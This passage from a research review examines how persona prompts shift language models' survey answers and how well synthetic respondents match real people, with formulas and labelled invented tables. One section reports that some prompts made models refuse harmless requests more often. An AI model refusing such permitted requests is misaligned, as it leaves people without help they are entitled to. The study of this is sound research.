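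They also tried a 171-word prompt that assigned no role but set out four principles from contemplative traditions: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. This prompt changed more than half of the survey positions and raised the *Safe* and *Alive* scores, bringing both closer to the human average. The effect sizes were 0.58 and 0.63, measured relative to the spread of the shifts across models. With eight models, these correspond to t-values of about 1.8 and 2.0, slightly below the usual significance threshold of 2.36.

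The contemplative prompt may have supplied the answers. The models' answers shifted towards nature being conscious and away from achievement being the purpose of life, and both changes match the outlook in the prompt. At 171 words, the prompt was also many times longer than the identity sentences. A control prompt of the same length, such as a biography of a tax accountant or an argument that the world is a machine, would have shown whether the content or the length mattered.

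### When a belief survives a change of identity

A belief that stays the same under every persona isn't necessarily the model's real view. One trivial explanation would be that nothing can move the scales, but the PI-18 results rule this out. The contemplative prompt moved two of the four scales somewhat, and long conversations moved all four.

But there may have been no reason for these identities to change the answers. Philosophers and tax accountants may not differ much from other people, or from each other, on whether the world is beautiful. A stronger test would use groups known to disagree. If a devout persona and an atheist persona gave the same response to "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose", that would be odd, since real believers and atheists presumably answer it differently.

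A shared answer could also come from the Assistant's voice carrying over into every persona. In the notation used earlier, a persona that doesn't move has P = D, so P − H equals D − H, and the persona differs from the people it represents by as much as the default does. If real tax accountants see the world much as other adults do, the accountant persona is wrong about them. Its stability then shows that the model plays accountants badly, and is little evidence of how deeply the model holds a belief.

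Comparing a model's default answers with its persona answers can't reveal an assumption that the model brings to all of them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues detected the bleak outlook only because they had answers from real people. A persona probe alone would have missed it, because it would have found almost no shift between the default and the personas.

### Safety and long conversations

The same prompts also affected how the models handled dangerous requests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used 300 harmful requests about science and medicine, and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Without a system prompt, the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always responded safely to the harmful requests, while the other five did so 36% to 72% of the time.

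The AI agent and philosopher identities had little effect on the share of safe responses. The tax accountant raised it moderately, and the tax evader and the contemplative prompt raised it sharply. The tax evader's increase came largely from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The contemplative prompt hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, though only four models were given both tests and had clear room to improve. An instruction to show boundless care could make a model more careful without changing any of its beliefs about the world.

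Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for a link between beliefs and safety. In the strongest of 39 correlations, models that moved further towards moral relativism also gave more safe responses (rank correlation 0.66). The researchers did not correct for picking the strongest of so many correlations, and models that moved further towards relativism also refused more harmless requests (0.53).

Conversation alone can also shift the default. In one experiment, two copies of the same model talked freely for 60 messages, and the questionnaires were then given with the conversation still in view. Scores rose on all four basic beliefs, and safe responses increased in every model that had room to improve. The increase was larger after conversations that drifted into meditative language, but those came mostly from different models than the rest. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also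 made harmful replies less common. A default measured in an empty conversation may therefore not describe the model later in a conversation.

### Counting words

Free writing avoids giving the model a list of positions, but then the researcher needs a way to compare thousands of texts. Raw word counts favour common words, and simple ratios favour rare ones, so Cheng and colleagues used a weighted log-odds ratio in *Marked Personas*, a measure that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of explanations for automated driving, uses the same measure. In slightly simpler notation, it is

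δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the number of times a word appears in each set of texts, and n₁ and n₂ are the total number of words in each set. The term α is a small head start that every word gets in both sets, in proportion to how common it is in a larger collection, and α₀ is the sum of all the head starts. A positive δ means that the word is more typical of the first set. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

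z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α))

Suppose a farmer persona and the default voice each write 10,000 words about poverty, and α₀ is 1,000. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Farmer | Default | α | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| church | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1.64 | 3.69 |
| tithe | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.43 | 1.07 |
| research | 2 | 24 | 1 | −2.12 | −3.47 |

"Tithe" has the largest ratio, but three uses are too few to rely on, and its z-score is below the 1.96 that Cheng and colleagues required. The z-score for "church" is well above that threshold. The negative score for "research" is the most useful of the three for a persona probe, because it identifies a word that is more common in the default voice.

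If 2,000 words didn't differ at all, about 100 would score above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance. The formula also treats every word as a separate observation, though one long answer about a church supper could supply ten of a word's thirty uses. Resampling whole answers instead of words gives a more realistic margin of error.

Cheng and colleagues' lists show why researchers should read the words as well as count them. Portrayals of Black women stood out for "strength" and "resilience", and those of Middle Eastern people for religious terms. Hardly any of these words look hostile, and software that scores tone rated the descriptions as very positive. When GPT wrote stories, the only distinctive words for the unmarked groups, apart from the labels themselves, were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

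A persona probe can use the same arithmetic, with the default in place of the unmarked group, but it needs a different task. If the prompt were "Describe yourself", the default would describe being an AI and the farmer would tell a life story. Both have to write about the same topic, such as poverty or a day in a small town.

### Essays by students nobody described

In *Marked Pedagogies*, a successor to *Marked Personas*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) include the baseline that the earlier paper lacked. They had four models comment on 600 essays by eighth-grade students. The prompt always told the model to act as an English teacher, but it described the student (as Black, say, or as unmotivated) only in some runs. These labels describe the student whose work the model is judging, so they are neither personas nor asker cues, but they show what a model assumes about someone it knows nothing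 about.

For each description, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words most typical of the resulting comments. They then measured what share of the feedback these words made up when the prompt didn't describe the student, and how many percentage points that share changed when the prompt named either side of a contrast.

| Words typical of comments to … | Share with student undescribed | Change when the prompt names this group | Change when the prompt names the contrasting group |
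|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievers | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (high achievers) |
| Female students | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male students) |
| Black students | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (white students) |
| Unmotivated students | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated students) |

By this measure, when the prompt didn't describe a student, the models treated the student more like a low achiever than a high achiever. They corrected spelling and grammar instead of inviting the student to develop an argument. That may be sensible, since many of the essays had plenty of spelling mistakes, but the same essays got quite different comments when the prompt called the writers high achievers.

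The row for Black students confirms that naming a default category changes what the model writes. Words such as "diverse" and "systemic" were more common when the prompt called the student white than when it left race out, and much more common when it called the student Black. In its use of these words, the model's writing about a student of unstated race was closer to its writing about a white student than about a Black one.

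Tan and colleagues also checked how much the lists depend on the task by comparing essays about community service with essays about a landform on Mars. The top words for achievement, learning needs and motivation overlapped by 63% to 72% between the two sets, but those for race and gender overlapped by only 24% to 38%, although many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms. A persona study that uses a single writing task may therefore be measuring how the model portrays a farmer responding to that particular task. In Tan and colleagues' study, about 300 essays per condition were enough for stable lists.

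### What stays the same under every identity

Lists of distinctive words leave out what the texts have in common, which may well include a default assumption. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) studied both the distinctive words and what the texts shared. They had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for children of 193 nationalities. They then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality until a classifier could no longer tell the stories apart.

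Removing 9% to 17% of the vocabulary left text that shared more multi-word sequences across countries than the original stories did, which suggests that the models had put local names, foods and places into much the same story. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with a boy who gets too much change in a shop and returns it. He can be Mark with a sandwich in Chicago or Biren with a samosa in Bangalore, while the rest of the story stays the same.

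For a persona probe, the plot that remains without local details such as the samosa is at least as interesting as those details. If children in every country learn about honesty through the same small episode, with the same reward, the model is applying one idea of honesty to all of them. Part of the sameness may come from the assignment, though, because a children's story in English on a moral theme is a narrow genre, and human writers might also follow a formula. Stories by writers from those countries would show how much variety to expect.

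Researchers can also find an assumption in free writing by contradicting it in the prompt and seeing whether the model returns to it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) did this with a story opening about a nurse "and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male. In some, the model brought in a new man as the main character and turned the nurse into a woman he knew. The share of such reversals could measure how strong a default is, which a question like "Can men be nurses?" would not reveal.

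### Describing real people

Asking a model to describe real people is a way to probe its worldview without personas. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had a range of popular models describe many politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations. The American models differed from one another on progressive values, broadly as people commonly suspect. The Chinese models divided into those with an international focus and those with a domestic one.

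This design removes the persona's error, P − H, because it doesn't rely on the model's impression of a Republican or a farmer. It also resembles ordinary use, since people ask chatbots who somebody is. But it measures each model mainly against other models, so it will miss an outlook they all share. Differences between models also don't prove the claim in the title, because companies in different countries use different training text and work under different laws. Either could affect how a model describes a politician, even if nobody at the company shares that view.

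The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* measures something similar with forced choices. Models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, over thousands of pairs, and the dashboard combines the choices into one ranking. Choices are easier to score than descriptions, but a ranking puts one name above another even when the model barely distinguishes them, and it doesn't show the model's reasons. A description of a union leader might present a strike as an achievement or as a disruption, and that wording shows more of the model's worldview than the leader's rank does.

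*LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles under political personas and found that the persona changed which people the articles mentioned. Progressive figures appeared more often under the left-leaning persona, and established institutional figures under the conservative one. With GPT-5-mini, even the section headings barely overlapped between personas.

The use of small words such as "the" and "of" hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. *LLMpedia* takes this as confirmation that the model keeps its identity beneath the personas. This is weak evidence, because a few very common words dominate the measure and almost any two encyclopedia articles in English would score highly. Measuring the similarity between articles by two different models would show whether the score is distinctive.

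## Checking the personas against the people they name

If a probe shows that the default voice is far from "a Republican", that distance is to the model's idea of a Republican. A claim about actual Republicans also requires the persona's error, P − H, which can't be calculated without their answers.

Pollsters and market researchers have spent several years measuring this error to find out whether silicon sampling could replace surveys. Their results also show where a persona probe's answers are likely to be wrong.

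*Speak vs. Know* (2026) recounts that Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon samples" in 2023 as a cheap substitute for members of different demographic groups. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running series of election surveys, and its predicted votes closely matched the participants' own. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared models with the American public on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center and found that the models over-represented some groups and under-represented others. Later studies found that personas reduce these differences but don't eliminate them.

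In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the characteristics of real ANES respondents and asked it how those people would feel about social and political groups. Its average answers were close to the real averages, but its answers varied less than the real ones.

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well models represent demographic groups and found conflicting conclusions. Some of the conflict may arise because papers mean different things by "accurate". A set of personas can match a group's average answer but not how much its members vary, or match the group's distribution of answers to every question but combine those answers in ways that hardly any real person would. Four errors need separate checks because each distorts a persona probe differently.

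### Wrong averages

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the share of each group that agrees with the statement "Churches help the poor more than the government does".

| Group | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 50% | 70% |
| Urban | 30% | 50% |

The urban personas agree 50% of the time and the rural personas 70%, while the real rates are 30% for urban people and 50% for rural people. The personas therefore reproduce the 20-point gap between the groups but overstate agreement in both by 20 points. If the model agreed 50% of the time without a persona, it would match the urban personas even though real rural people agree at that rate.

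In the largest recent check of group averages, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with those of real groups in ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer. In the table above, that rule would assign 40% to every group and be off by 10 points for each, half the personas' error.

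It would be easy to conclude that the models know nothing about the groups, but a little algebra shows why that doesn't follow. Let H_g be a real group's average, H̄ the average of all the groups, and P_g the persona's answer. One can write

P_g = H̄ + b + k(H_g − H̄) + e_g

where b is an error that all the personas share, k is the factor by which the model stretches or shrinks the real differences between groups, and e_g is an error peculiar to one group. If V is the variance of the real group averages and s² is the variance of the peculiar errors (assuming that these average zero and are unrelated to the real differences), then

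average squared error of the personas = b² + (k − 1)²V + s²

average squared error of the survey average = V

The personas in the table have k = 1 and no peculiar errors, so they reproduce the difference between rural and urban people perfectly. They still do worse than the survey average, 400 to 100, because their shared error, b, is 20. Real groups often differ by only a few points, so even a modest shared error is enough to make personas less accurate than the survey average. A model with no other errors could double every gap between groups and still tie with the survey average.

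Ratto does report problems that a shared error can't explain. The models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and they were less accurate for ethnic and racial minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center compared its polling with "digital twins", which are personas built from individual respondents' profiles. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults.

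An error that is larger for one party is the worst kind for a political probe, because the model's default may look closer to Democrats only because the model portrays them more accurately.

Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. After three mostly discouraging attempts, the survey company Verasight built the strongest synthetic poll it could. It reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that this poll missed by about 2 points on familiar political questions and by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic polls doing badly. The pattern is still plausible, because a model's training text includes many published polls on abortion but may include none on last month's controversy.

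### Gaps that are too wide

In the next invented example, the personas have the right overall average if the two groups are the same size, but they exaggerate the difference between the groups.

| Group | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 50% | 65% |
| Urban | 30% | 15% |

Suppose the default voice agrees 35% of the time, which is 5 points from real urban people and 15 from real rural people. But it is 20 points from the urban personas and 30 from the rural ones. Comparing it only with the personas would therefore make its answers look moderate, when they are fairly typical of real urban people.

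Smith and colleagues also report in the Pew study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a comparison sample of real people scored 1.02 on a measure of the gap between groups. Personas built from demographic facts alone scored 1.18 with Qwen3.8-27B and 1.48 with Gemma-4-26B, so the size of the exaggeration depends heavily on the model.

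Models don't exaggerate the differences between groups on every topic, however. Ratto found that they widened some gaps by education, sex and race, but erased differences in people's reports of access to services and other everyday experiences. A factor k estimated on questions about politics therefore won't correct a persona's answers about health. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), discussed below, likewise cites a finding that the bias in models' answers to the World Values Survey changes from topic to topic.

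### Too little variety within a group

Real groups contain people who disagree. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how 100 rural people and 100 rural personas might respond to the same statement about churches.

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Unsure | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Personas | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

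The personas and the real rural people have the same average answer. But one in ten of the real people strongly disagrees, and none of the personas do. If the default voice also strongly disagrees, a researcher who looked only at the personas would conclude that no rural person gives the same answer.

The Pew Research Center's synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal. Pew had listed understated disagreement among the usual problems in an earlier summary of such research. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 real respondents and asked the models 20 questions. The models' answers understated the diversity of opinion.

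The way researchers ask may be one reason a persona's answers vary less than those of the people it describes. A persona such as "a 67-year-old retired wheat farmer" fits thousands of people, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will give the majority's answer for all of them. Making the model's answers more random is only a partial fix, because it also produces answers that no farmer would give.

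### Answers that don't go together

A worldview is a set of beliefs that a person holds together, so the relations between answers matter as much as the answers. The example here uses two statements, A ("Hard work usually brings success") and B ("Most poor people could escape poverty if they tried"), and its counts are again invented.

| | Agree with both | Only with A | Only with B | With neither |
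|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Personas | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose half of the real people and half of the personas agree with statement A, and the same is true of statement B. Comparing the two groups one question at a time would show no difference. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.6 among the people and zero among the personas. If the model agrees with A and rejects B by default, its answers match those of 10% of the people and 25% of the personas.

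Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this error. They took 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey (2,594 respondents) and 100 from the 2024 ANES (5,453 respondents). Six models answered as people with given attributes, such as women in their thirties, in batches of 100 synthetic respondents. The prompt for each question included up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers, which gave the models some chance to be consistent. Kumagae and Kaneko also shuffled the attributes and the questions, which guards against the order effects that Shor and colleagues found.

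They treated each respondent as a point in a space with 100 dimensions, one for each answer, and measured how far each real person was from the nearest synthetic one. The respondent coverage gap is

RCG = d₉₅(real → nearest synthetic) / d₉₅(real → nearest other real)

where d₉₅ is the distance that 95% of the real people fall within. A value of 1 means that the synthetic respondents cover the population as well as another sample of people would. When Kumagae and Kaneko tried it with another sample of people, they got 1.001 and 1.000.

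| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Statistical model with pairwise correlations | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models, after calibration | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

The third row comes from a generator that picks each answer at random, in proportion to how often real members of the group gave it and independently of the other answers. It produces the kind of population shown in the personas' row of the invented example, and every language model did worse than the generator. This comparison favors the generator, because it had access to the real answers and the models didn't. The first row is the fairer target, and the models missed it too.

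The models' raw scores mix this error with the earlier ones, since a persona with the wrong averages will also be far from real people. To separate them, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the synthetic answers until each question had the same distribution as in the real group, while keeping the combinations of answers as intact as they could. After this calibration, the models did slightly better than independent answers, closing between 5% and 29% of the distance from independent answers to real people, compared with 64% to 75% for the statistical model. Language models therefore capture something about which opinions go together, but much less than a table of correlations does.

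Models with similar scores can also fail in opposite ways. On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B produced respondents who were unusually close to real people, but they clustered around typical ones and didn't cover the rest. On the ANES, GPT-5.4-nano produced some combinations of answers that resembled nobody in the sample. Adding respondents didn't fix either problem. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones, the three models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested at this size still scored 1.09 to 1.13, while independent answers reached 1.003.

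A correlation score from earlier research would have missed all this. On the World Values Survey, the independent answers scored 0.994, and two halves of the real sample scored 0.995 against each other. The score compares groups' averages across questions, so shuffling the answers among the members of a group doesn't change it.

Asking every question in a new conversation stops the model from copying its earlier answers, but it also means that 100 runs of the same persona can't be treated as 100 people, because nothing connects the answers to different questions. A study that compares averages should still keep the conversations separate. A study of whether the model's default combination of views is typical of a group should either take the combinations from real respondents' answers or run a second version in which each simulated respondent's earlier answers stay in the conversation.

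### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied persona collapse, in which answers under many different personas resemble one another more than real people's do. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 characteristics each, from age and politics to hobbies and appearance, and gave them to eight models, mostly small or medium-sized open ones. The models then answered, in persona, a 44-item personality questionnaire that 2,058 Americans had also answered.

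Three measures describe the resulting cloud of answers. *Coverage* draws a small sphere around each real person, reaching as far as a few of that person's nearest neighbours, and counts the share of spheres that contain at least one persona. *Uniformity* detects clumps, using the Hopkins statistic:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Here u is the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest persona, and w is the distance from a persona to the nearest other persona. H is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered irregularly and approaches 1 when they sit in tight clumps, because w is then tiny. *Complexity* estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers vary around each point. It is needed because a single winding line of personas can pass through most of the spheres. In a demonstration by Xiao and colleagues, such a line reached a coverage of 0.89.

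The table adds two of their other measures. "Options used" is 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas choosing each of the five answers. It is 5 if all five are equally popular and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. In the invented table about churches, it is 3.8 for the real people and 1.5 for the personas. The last column gives the difference between the average scores of personas described as high and low on a trait, divided by the spread within each set.

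| Respondents | Coverage | Complexity | Clumping (H) | Options used | High–low difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 | 7.7 |
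| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models gave answers that clumped together more than people's did and varied in at most about half as many directions. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, gave varied and evenly spread answers, but almost none of them were near a real person's.

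The comparison with people is less exact than it appears in the table. Real people have a coverage of 1.00 because their sample is compared with itself, and a new sample of Americans would probably score somewhat lower. The personas also came from many countries and combined their characteristics at random, so there was no particular reason to expect their answers to fall where Americans' do. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the answers of one model, Qwen3-32B, using the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, the answers still formed separate clusters.

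They read the last column as a sign of exaggerated differences, noting that psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". That standard applies to natural groups such as men and women. Personas instructed to differ in the trait being measured should differ by more. If people were sorted into thirds by their scores on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4.1, which is what CoSER-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B produced. The values from 7.7 to 13.7 are far too high even so. But trait scores run from 1 to 5, so two averages can't be more than 4 points apart, and a value of 13.7 on one trait would require a spread of less than 0.3 points within each set. Much of the effect must therefore come from the same lack of variety as before, with extroverts who are all equally extroverted.

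Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned on literary characters, answered "3" to 83.7% of the personality items but used more of the scale than any other model when judging 131 moral scenarios. With Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 personas gave the same answer on 17 of the scenarios. A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral judgements. Without human answers to the scenarios, though, it is hard to know how much politics should explain.

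In free self-introductions, the models mentioned a persona's gender 89% of the time and its country 86%, but its age only 30% and its social class 23%. A comparison of a rich persona with a poor one may therefore show no shift simply because the model has dropped the persona's class. Researchers can't solve this problem by adding more personas. Yao found more variety with 20 personas than with fewer, but Xiao and colleagues gained little coverage by going from 50 to 1,100.

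### The case for silicon sampling

Defenders of silicon sampling can reply that many of these tests demand more than most users need. A persona probe rarely needs to predict what one particular farmer will say. It needs a group's average and perhaps the spread, which models estimate best. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models reproduced the overall distribution of a group's answers reasonably well, even though they predicted individuals no better than simple statistical baselines. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports similarly poor results for individuals, with an average correlation of 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts across 164 outcomes in 19 studies. Results this weak would rule out a product that promises to simulate a customer, but they matter much less for a study of averages.

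Models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* came much closer to the real distribution of answers when asked for that distribution than when asked for a single answer in character. A model may correctly estimate that 30% of a group disagrees and still give the majority answer every time it plays a member.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also makes a good case that, under some conditions, modern models can estimate a group's overall judgement better than human annotators, including members of the group. This can happen because of sampling error. If opinions in a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of four members will typically be off by about 1 point, so a model that is off by 0.8 is more accurate. It doesn't matter for this estimate that the model's answers vary too little.

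Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Such an experiment compares people who saw one message with people who saw another, so if a simulated population is too left-wing by the same amount in both conditions, the error cancels. Predicting these results is useful, but it can't validate a persona's position on a scale, because the error that cancels is the one a persona probe needs to measure.

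Elections are a harder test, since nobody knows the answer in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the parties in 14 races, compared with 6.4 for same-day polling averages. Verasight concludes that the synthetic polls did not beat real surveys, but with only 14 races the difference could be luck. The ratio of the squared errors is about 1.7, and if the errors were independent it would have to be about 2.5 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

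Personas also match people better when they are built from better information about them. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, derived personas from public records of behaviour and found that the match with survey answers improved substantially when they assigned the personas to the right demographic groups. They also built personas from survey answers, and those built from more answers generalised better to new questions. Kumagae and Kaneko also found that more answers helped. Showing a model all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, improved coverage in all twelve combinations of model and survey, though never to the level of the statistical model. But a persona built from a farmer's earlier answers no longer shows what the model associates with being a farmer.

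Calibration corrects averages almost by definition, because it replaces the model's distribution with the real one. But it requires the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace, so a pollster has to ask what the simulation adds. On any question with good human data, a persona probe can compute D − H directly and doesn't need the persona to measure distance. The persona is useful on questions that no survey covers, where its accuracy on neighbouring questions is the only guide to how far to trust it.

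That guide can mislead, because models may have memorized published results. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the match between models and people fell significantly, though the drop varied by model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites evidence that models change their answers in response to rewording that doesn't affect people's answers. A persona that passes on a famous survey question should therefore also have to pass on an unpublished one.

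### What the errors reveal about the default

A pollster wants to get rid of these errors. For someone studying the default voice, they are also data. If the default's answers leak into every persona, the personas' errors will contain traces of it. Under the mixture described earlier, each persona is

P_g = (1 − λ)H_g + λD

and rearranging this in terms of the errors above gives

b = λ(D − H̄) and k = 1 − λ

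So a leak moves the average of all the personas towards the default and shrinks the gaps between them. Exaggerated gaps like those in the Pew study therefore can't come from a leak alone. They have to come from the model's picture of the groups, which also gives some groups a marked vocabulary. A leak and exaggeration can also occur together and partly cancel. A model that doubled the real gap and then mixed the result equally with the default would get the gap right but the average wrong.

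Two groups on opposite sides of the model's default help separate the explanations. In this invented example, the default answer is 4 on a ten-point scale, and the national average is 5.

| | Left-wing group | Right-wing group |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2 | 8 |
| Personas that are half default | 3 | 6 |
| Personas with an exaggerated gap | 1 | 9 |
| Personas that agree too readily | 3 | 9 |
| Personas that ignore the group | 5 | 5 |

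A leak pulls both groups towards 4 from opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing raises both. One question isn't enough to tell which is happening, but with a few hundred, a researcher can regress the personas' average on both the real average and the default's answer. If the default's answer still helps to predict the personas' average after controlling for the real average, some of it is probably leaking. Correlating the personas' error with the default's distance from the public would be a mistake, because both quantities include the public's average, just as both included the default in Törnberg and Schimmel's correlation.

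The scenarios on which every Qwen3-4B persona agreed are a good place to compare the personas with real people. If real conservatives and liberals disagree on a scenario, and the model without a persona gives the same answer as the personas, the personas are probably repeating the model's default. If the default answer is different, the model may just have a safe reply that it gives whenever it plays a character.

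The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is a lack of training data about the group. A model trained on little text about wheat farmers may fall back on the national average, the middle of the scale or its own default. In the example, personas that all answer 5 suggest the national average, and personas that all answer 4 suggest the default. The test works only on questions where the national average and the default are far apart, so researchers should choose such questions.

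Even then, a persona may give the default answer because the model doesn't know the group's views or because it doesn't use what it knows. To find out which, the researcher can ask the model, with no persona, how many out of 100 Republicans would agree with the statement. If the figure is accurate but the Republican persona still answers wrongly, the model had the knowledge and didn't use it in character. Another check, used in *Speak vs. Know*, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers with the distribution it states in words for the same group and question, and measures how often the two disagree about the most likely answer.

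*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang) estimates the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity. These estimates matched the groups' real opinion distributions 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. This is evidence that at least some of the error in persona answers does not come from a lack of information, although the method has to learn how to read the activity, and that learning may account for some of the accuracy.

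An exaggerated gap needs the same check before a researcher treats it as part of the model's worldview. If the model's estimate for Republicans is as extreme as its Republican persona, the model has a mistaken belief about Republicans, which is likely to show up when it advises a Democrat on how to talk to one. If the estimate is accurate and only the persona is extreme, the exaggeration comes from how the model plays the role.

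Real differences between groups that disappear when a model plays personas can be just as informative. Ratto's models erased differences in access to services. If a model reports those differences correctly when asked directly but leaves them out in character, it may be giving all its personas the same access to doctors and offices. If it gives the wrong figures when asked directly, its information about who gets help is wrong, and its default advice may assume a clinic that the user doesn't have.

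## Testing whether a persona changes more than the answers

A persona can match real people's survey answers and still be surface imitation, like the rural persona that praised church charity but drafted the same town budget as the default. A persona shift counts as more than that if it meets three conditions:

- It predicts answers to new questions. If the churchgoing farmer's answers about poverty reflect a general trust in church and family over government, a researcher should be able to use them to predict his answers about disaster relief.
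- It survives rewording of both the persona and the questions.
- It appears in behaviour that the persona text doesn't mention. A farmer "who gives generously to his church" will give to the church because the prompt told him to. How he would divide a town's money is a better test.

### Predicting persona effects on new questions

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026), Yufan Zhou and colleagues tested versions of the first two conditions. They wrote 287 one-line persona statements, such as "You regularly care for an elderly relative", covering 57 attributes from age and religious belief to sleep quality. Seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, then chose between options A and B on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements.

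Zhou and colleagues define a persona effect as the change in the log odds of an answer when one attribute changes:

d = ln[P(A | persona 1) / P(B | persona 1)] − ln[P(A | persona 2) / P(B | persona 2)]

One question offers a choice between joining a neighbourhood clean-up (A) and visiting an exhibition (B). Suppose a model picks the clean-up with probability 0.8 as someone who attends religious services weekly and 0.6 as someone who never does. The log odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the effect, which is the difference between them, is 0.98. A change in probability from 0.95 to 0.98 has nearly the same effect (0.95), although a researcher who collected 100 answers per persona might not notice the change.

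The effect is the difference between two persona shifts, so the default answer cancels out of this formula and doesn't affect the results.

The next step was to find a rule for how post-training changes these effects. If x is an effect in the base model and y is the same effect after post-training, the simplest rule multiplies every effect by one number, ŷ = gx. A more flexible rule has a separate multiplier, or gain, for each of the 171 combinations of attribute and task. Zhou and colleagues fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, using the score

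Q² = 1 − Σw(y − ŷ)² / Σwy²

where the weights w stop attributes with many versions from dominating. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that personas make no difference scores 0.

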